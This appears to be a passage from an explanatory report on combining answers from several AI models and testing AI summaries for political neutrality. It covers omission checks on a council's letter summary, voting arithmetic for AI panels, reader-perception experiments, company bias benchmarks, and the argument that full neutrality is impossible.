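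The summary keeps the main points of 9 of the 11 supporters but only 5 of the 8 opponents. This looks biased towards supporters, so the council can compare the result with random groups, as Zhu and colleagues did. Three of the five letters whose main points were left out came from opponents. A random group of eight letters would include at least three of those five about 30% of the time, so the difference is weak evidence that the model favours supporters. The missing points still need to be put back in.

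A corrected version, only 18 words longer than the original, might read: "Of 20 letters, 11 support the closure, eight oppose it and one asks for a summer trial first. Supporters mostly want a quieter, cleaner street, and two ask for early-morning deliveries. Five opponents expect shops to lose trade. Two say that people who cannot walk far must be able to reach the door by car, and one expects more traffic past the school."

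The council may not have time to check all 400 letters. A random sample of 60 will almost certainly include at least one of the 30 letters from people who cannot walk far, but it has a 44% chance of missing a point that only five letters make. Even if the summary keeps every point in the sample, it could still omit a main point from up to about 5% of all the letters, or 20. This is why the first step adds unusual letters to the random ones.

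A capable model can do much of the listing and matching. Preferably, it should be a different model from the one that wrote the summary, since the same model may overlook a point twice. A person should check the points it marks as kept as well as those it marks as lost, because a blurred point is easy to mistake for a kept one. The last step still requires the letter-writers, since even the judge that Zhu and colleagues trained for the purpose predicted people's ratings only moderately well. The council could send the draft to all 30 people who cannot walk far and to 30 other writers chosen at random, and ask both groups, "What did you tell us that is missing here?"

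## Presenting the result and testing its neutrality

A user rarely sees the votes, letters or forecasts behind an aggregate. Suppose a system asks fourteen AI models whether the main street carries more than 8,000 cars on a weekday, and eight answer yes. The system can show only "yes", the 8–6 vote, or all fourteen answers. Showing only "yes" hides the disagreement, but showing the vote alone can make a sound answer look like a random guess.

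### How much disagreement to expect

Sasahara and colleagues calculated how often users would see a divided panel in the ideal case of the jury theorem, where every adviser is competent and independent. They call a panel visibly split if at least two advisers take each side, because a lone dissenter may simply have made a mistake. If each of n advisers is right with probability p, and q = 1 − p, then

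**chance of a visible split = 1 − pⁿ⁻¹(p + nq) − qⁿ⁻¹(q + np)**

The first subtracted term is the chance that at most one adviser is wrong, and the second is the chance that at most one is right. For 20 advisers who are each right 90% of the time, the first term is 39% and the second is practically zero, so users see a split 61% of the time, even though the majority is right more than 99.999% of the time.

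Splits and correct majorities both become more common as a panel grows. If each adviser is right at least 80% of the time, a correct majority is always more likely than a split. Below 80%, splits eventually become at least as likely, at 14 advisers for an accuracy of 70% and at 6 for an accuracy of 60%. The boundary is at 80% because, in large panels, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (2√(pq))ⁿ and the chance of near-unanimity like pⁿ, where p is each adviser's accuracy, q = 1 − p and n is the number of advisers. These rates are equal when 4pq = p², which means p = 4q, or 80% accuracy. A panel can be both divided and right, so more frequent splits are no reason to keep panels small.

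The margin of the vote tells a user much more than the fact that there was a split. With independent and equally accurate advisers, each vote on one side cancels a vote on the other, so

**odds that the majority is right = (p/q)ᵐ, where m is the margin in votes**

If 14 advisers are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the vote. An 8–6 vote has a margin of two, so the odds that the majority is right are (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, and the probability falls to 0.845. Two advisers who agreed would provide the same evidence. A 10–4 vote raises the probability to 0.994, so a user who reads "10 out of 14" as a 71% chance is much too doubtful, if the advisers really are independent.

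Real panels do not meet the formula's assumptions, so it gives too high a probability for them. A better figure is the share of the panel's past 8–6 splits in which the majority was right.

Sasahara and colleagues propose testing three displays against one another: the separate answers, the answers with their margin and an estimated confidence, and a single reconciled answer that lets users open the full panel. Nobody yet knows which leads to the best decisions. The one exception they make to reconciling the answers is that a warning of serious risk should stay visible even if it comes from a minority, as when one of several diagnostic systems suspects cancer.

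### When agreement is a warning

Too little disagreement can also be a bad sign. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary laboratory test that shows whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy and is right 70% of the time. But 1% of pots contain an additive that makes the test say "Britain" 90% of the time, wherever the pot came from. Starting from even odds, five "Britain" results in a row raise the probability of British origin to 95%. The probability then falls to 90% after ten and 62% after twenty. Twenty tests that each err 30% of the time should almost never all agree, so when they do, the additive is the more likely explanation.

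The same arithmetic applies to witnesses at a police line-up. Gunn and colleagues assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13% of the time. If one line-up in a hundred biases witnesses towards the suspect, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95% certain. The Sanhedrin, an ancient Jewish court, had a similar rule that acquitted a defendant if all the judges found him guilty of a capital crime.

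For AI panels, the equivalent of the pot's additive could be a false web page that every model has read. But confidence falls this sharply only if unanimity would otherwise be surprising. Twenty independent advisers who are each right 95% of the time all agree on the right answer in 36% of cases, so even with a 1% risk of the same fault, their unanimous answer is more than 99% likely to be right. Gunn and colleagues also point out that if the faulty tests still carry some information, confidence eventually recovers as results accumulate.

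Actual panels look more like this milder case. The majority answer from Kohli's nine models was right far more often when all nine agreed than when they split. Unanimity is therefore a reason to look for a common source before relying on an answer, but not a reason to reverse it.

A builder can also check many questions for missing disagreement, which Sasahara and colleagues call a "dissent deficit". Kohli's nine models were all correct on 29% of the sentence pairs, whereas nine independent models with the same average accuracy would all have been correct on about 3%. Mixing easy and hard questions can produce part of such a gap. For example, 20 independent advisers who are always right on half the questions and right 80% of the time on the rest have an average accuracy of 90% and split visibly 47% of the time. With the same average accuracy on equally hard questions, they would split visibly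 61% of the time. The builder should therefore compare questions of similar difficulty.

### Whether readers see AI summaries as neutral

People don't always assume a machine is impartial. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?*, an older experiment on political news, found that readers saw AI journalists as less biased than human ones but trusted them less. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a news article about a proposed policy to a nationally representative sample of 3,861 people. Labelling the article as AI-generated made it seem less accurate, and presenting both sides of the policy did not change that effect.

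Impressions of bias also depend on details that contain no information about bias. In *Prior beliefs & automated fact checking*, people judged an AI fact-checker slightly less biased when it was described as "industry leading" and 97% accurate than when it was described only as 97% accurate.

Summaries can change opinions even if readers have doubts about them. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025) showed 2,004 people mock search pages about four debated health issues. Each page had an AI summary that stressed benefits, one that stressed harms, or no summary. Attitudes moved toward the side the summary stressed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries about harms also changed what people intended to do and which policies they supported, but summaries about benefits had effects on these too small to distinguish from chance.

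The researchers made these summaries one-sided on purpose, so the experiment shows how far a slanted summary can move readers, but not how slanted ordinary summaries are. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) studied browsers' summaries of news pages and found them less politically biased and less negative than the articles. That is a gain in impartiality, but it doesn't show that the summaries kept each side's points, since removing either loaded words or arguments can make a text sound calmer.

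An "AI-generated" label does little to protect readers from a slanted text. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about public policies, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The messages moved the opinions of over 1,500 Americans by almost 10 points, according to Hedrih (2026) in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*. They were equally persuasive whether the label named an AI or a human expert, although most participants believed the label.

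A warning about partisan bias has more effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had GPT-4.1 talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception each of them held. They instructed the model to argue truthfully for the view most economists take. Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. It fell by 0.86 points, or 28% less, when participants first read that the model's training data favoured the opposing party and saw a picture of its maker's chief executive with one of that party's politicians. The warned participants wrote and argued more, so they were resisting the model rather than ignoring it. A general note that models have biases which their makers try to correct reduced persuasion significantly less than the partisan warnings did.

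By the economists' standard, the partisan warning made people's beliefs less accurate. It gave them a reason to distrust everything the model wrote but no way to tell its good arguments from its bad ones, so a useful label has to be more specific.

### The companies' tests

In late 2025, two AI developers published tests of political neutrality. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair make similar requests from opposing sides, for example about Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. A grader model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks whether both answers are similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence.

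In Anthropic's test of even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Small differences between these scores mean little, partly because Anthropic tested GPT-5 and Gemini without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives its model) and the other models with one. Anthropic says system prompts can noticeably change the result.

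The main score measures whether a model treats users on both sides alike, not whether any single answer is balanced. A model can get full marks by writing two equally good one-sided essays. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than the other models, but it did this in only 46% of its answers. A council that reads one summary needs that summary to be balanced. Treating both sides alike also doesn't guarantee accuracy, because a model can invent equally impressive evidence for each.

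The grader is another weak point. On individual pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar test agreed only 85% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that models grade more consistently than people. But models make many of the same errors, so they may agree partly because they share an idea of what sounds balanced. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4, and that GPT-5 sometimes accepted answers that sounded helpful and neutral but did not follow the prompt.

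OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) tests models with about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. GPT-5 grades each answer for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored at worst 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Neutral questions caused little bias, charged questions caused more, and charged liberal questions caused the most.

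OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. But most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If 1% were political, the estimate would allow bias in up to 1% of those. OpenAI left web search out of the test because separate systems find and select the sources, which is a larger gap for anyone judging an aggregator. A model could score well by summarising its sources evenly, yet still draw on a very lopsided set of pages when it searches the web.

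### Asking people on both sides

*Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises the company tests as proprietary and opaque. That is unfair to Anthropic, which published its prompts and grading instructions. The paper objects more convincingly that the tests reduce politics to a single American left–right line and that their scores come from models instead of people who hold the opposing views.

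Their own definition is based on approval. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other side less. The neutral answer is the one on the frontier for which the two sides' approval is closest to equal. To apply this definition, the researchers took 200 prompts on 20 divisive American issues from Reddit posts, many of them angry or slanted, and collected eight AI answers to each. For each of four issues, 7,434 people stated their position and rated one answer without knowing which model had written it. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

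| Answer | More conservative side | More liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| GPT, arguing the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| GPT, arguing the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT, a short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Grok's default answers show why equal approval isn't enough. Liberals and conservatives liked them about equally, but both liked the two-paragraph answers better. The two-paragraph format came closest to the researchers' definition of neutral on 60% of the issues, and no other kind of answer did so on more than 15%. The default answers of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all pleased liberals more on average, though on some issues, such as school vouchers, most models' defaults pleased conservatives more.

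Giving both sides a paragraph lowered approval by only about 6 points on average compared with taking the reader's side, but the drop was much larger on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26 points on abortion and liberals' by 14 on police funding, because people objected to seeing the other side's case at all. One participant complained that there were not two sides to the question of school vouchers.

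Participants also rated whether each answer was fair, unbiased and inclusive of their view, and all these ratings rose and fell together. Stray and colleagues conclude that the ratings measured one underlying attitude. If so, readers' ratings can't distinguish impartiality from coverage of the reader's view, and they can't detect a false statement that both sides find plausible. The study covered only disputes about values. The researchers suspect that having to satisfy both sides would also make answers more accurate, but they haven't tested this on factual disputes.

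### Coverage of reasonable positions

Another kind of test measures how much of the range of opinion an answer includes. The Overton window is the range of positions that a society treats as reasonable, and an answer is Overton-pluralistic if it presents all of them. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a score in a study with 1,208 Americans and 60 questions. For each question they received, participants wrote down their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on one another's statements. The researchers used the votes to sort people into groups with similar views. A view counted as covered if its group gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

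The score is the share of views covered, averaged over the questions. On gun control, for example, the researchers found six views. An answer that covers only the two held by 61% and 5% of participants scores 2/6, or 0.33. A second version weights views by how many people hold them, so the same answer scores 0.66. The first version suits a council that wants to hear every position. If the council wants most residents to find their own views in the answer, the second is a better fit.

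The models averaged only 0.35 to 0.41 on the unweighted score. If a view counts as covered when any of the eight models covers it, the score rises to 0.69. Some of this rise is luck, since each view gets eight chances to pass the threshold. Still, the result suggests that pooling answers can add coverage even where it adds little accuracy, provided the merged text keeps what each answer contributed.

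Answers that seem neutral may cover fewer viewpoints. Across seven models, those with higher coverage tended to look more slanted to raters in an earlier study, with a correlation of −0.41. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that a bland, centrist answer offends nobody but leaves out most positions. That explanation is plausible, but seven models are too few to establish the pattern.

Coverage scores also need checking. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends pairing coverage with a check for validity, which is whether people hold or can defend the positions an answer lists, and removing paraphrases so that one position doesn't count twice. It also points out that the result depends on who proposed the reference views and who judged them reasonable. For example, a test built on American opinions can't show whether an answer covers views held in Nigeria.

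*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer views once the user reveals a belief. A builder should therefore ask each test question once neutrally, once as a supporter and once as an opponent. If the answer to the supporter leaves out the opponents' reasons, a good score on neutral prompts is a poor guide to what committed users will read.

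### Whether neutrality is possible at all

These tests disagree partly because "neutral" has several meanings. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that no system can satisfy them all. Neutrality rests on values such as tolerance, which some people reject. The midpoint between left and right is also a political position, and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. No one can fully verify neutrality either, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and the intentions of the system's designers are hidden. People's biases also enter through the training data and the ratings used in training, and a model that is balanced on average can still give a slanted answer in a single case.

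Following the philosopher Joseph Raz, Fisher and colleagues treat neutrality as a matter of degree and describe eight ways to approximate it, each with a drawback. Refusing to answer treats all sides alike but helps nobody, and it could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Presenting every reasonable view is fairer, but it makes the answer long and may lend weak positions too much credibility. Two of the approximations conflict, because a system can't both give everyone the same answer and reflect each user's own leanings.

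Someone also has to decide which questions deserve balance. Fisher and colleagues thought that questions based on the UN's declaration of human rights should get a direct answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 69% of them. That figure is rough, because another model labeled the answers and human reviewers agreed with its labels only about 75% of the time. Developers will call those answers evasive or neutral depending on whether they consider human rights settled.

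One reply, which Fisher and colleagues discuss themselves, is that a narrower neutrality may be achievable. A government can justify its policies without claiming that one way of life is better than another, as long as people accept that this restraint itself rests on values such as tolerance. Stray and colleagues offer a more practical reply, that neutrality serves to keep the trust of people who disagree. Surveys can measure that trust, which makes the idea testable. But it doesn't refute the impossibility argument, since someone still has to choose the issue, define its sides and decide that each side's approval should count equally.

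The argument rules out an answer that is neutral by every standard, but we can still compare answers by a stated standard. If one summary of the council's letters keeps nine of the supporters' eleven points and five of the opponents' eight, and another keeps all nineteen, the second is better on coverage whatever the right theory of neutrality is. A claim of neutrality should therefore name its standard (such as equal treatment of opposing requests, equal approval, or coverage of views) and the country and period in which it was tested.

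### What an honest label states

Fisher and colleagues propose a "Political Nutrition Label" for whole AI systems. It would describe a model's leanings on several dimensions, its training data and the people who evaluated it, with separate labels for different countries. An aggregated answer needs a more specific label, because its leanings also depend on the sources used for that answer. A reader should be able to find out whose views were counted, how many of the sources were independent, which rule combined them and what is missing. The table uses invented details to show how this might look for a traffic question and for the council's letters.

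| | Does the street carry more than 8,000 cars? | What do the letters say about closure? |
|---|---|---|
| Who counted | Nine AI models, which all read the same 12 web pages | 400 people who chose to write, not a random sample of residents |
| How many were independent | The pages draw on two traffic counts. Judging by past errors, the nine models are worth about two | 80 people sent the same campaign letter. We count 80 supporters but list its arguments once |
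| Rule | Majority of first answers: 7 yes, 2 no. The majority was right in 42 of 50 past votes with this split | One person, one vote: 248 support closure. A model wrote the summary and two people checked it |
| Left out | Both dissenting models relied on the older count, which found 7,400 cars | Residents who did not write. Points made in only one letter are in the appendix |

The second row needs the most care because independence means different things in the two columns. Eighty copies of a campaign letter express the support of eighty people, so they count in full when the council wants to know how many writers favour closure, but they would count only once as evidence that closure raises takings. The label for the letters also gives no probability of being right, since no observation could confirm one. Sasahara and colleagues add that people, not an AI system alone, should decide whether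 a question has a true answer. Treating a contested issue as settled for millions of users could hide a legitimate disagreement.

Most readers will look only at the first line or two, so the most damaging limitation belongs there. In the case of the letters, this is that the writers were self-selected, and in the case of the traffic count, that the nine models relied on only two counts. The details can go behind a link, along with the full votes and any original texts whose authors agree to share them.

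The labelling experiments tested statements about who wrote a text, not about how its sources were combined, so a builder should test this kind of label before relying on it. Asking readers whether they find the label trustworthy would be a poor test, given the effect of the words "industry leading". A better test is to show people labelled answers to past questions, some right and some wrong, and see whether the label helps them rely more on the right ones. For the letters, the council can ask readers what share of the whole town supports closure, and an answer of 62% would show that the reader missed the first line.
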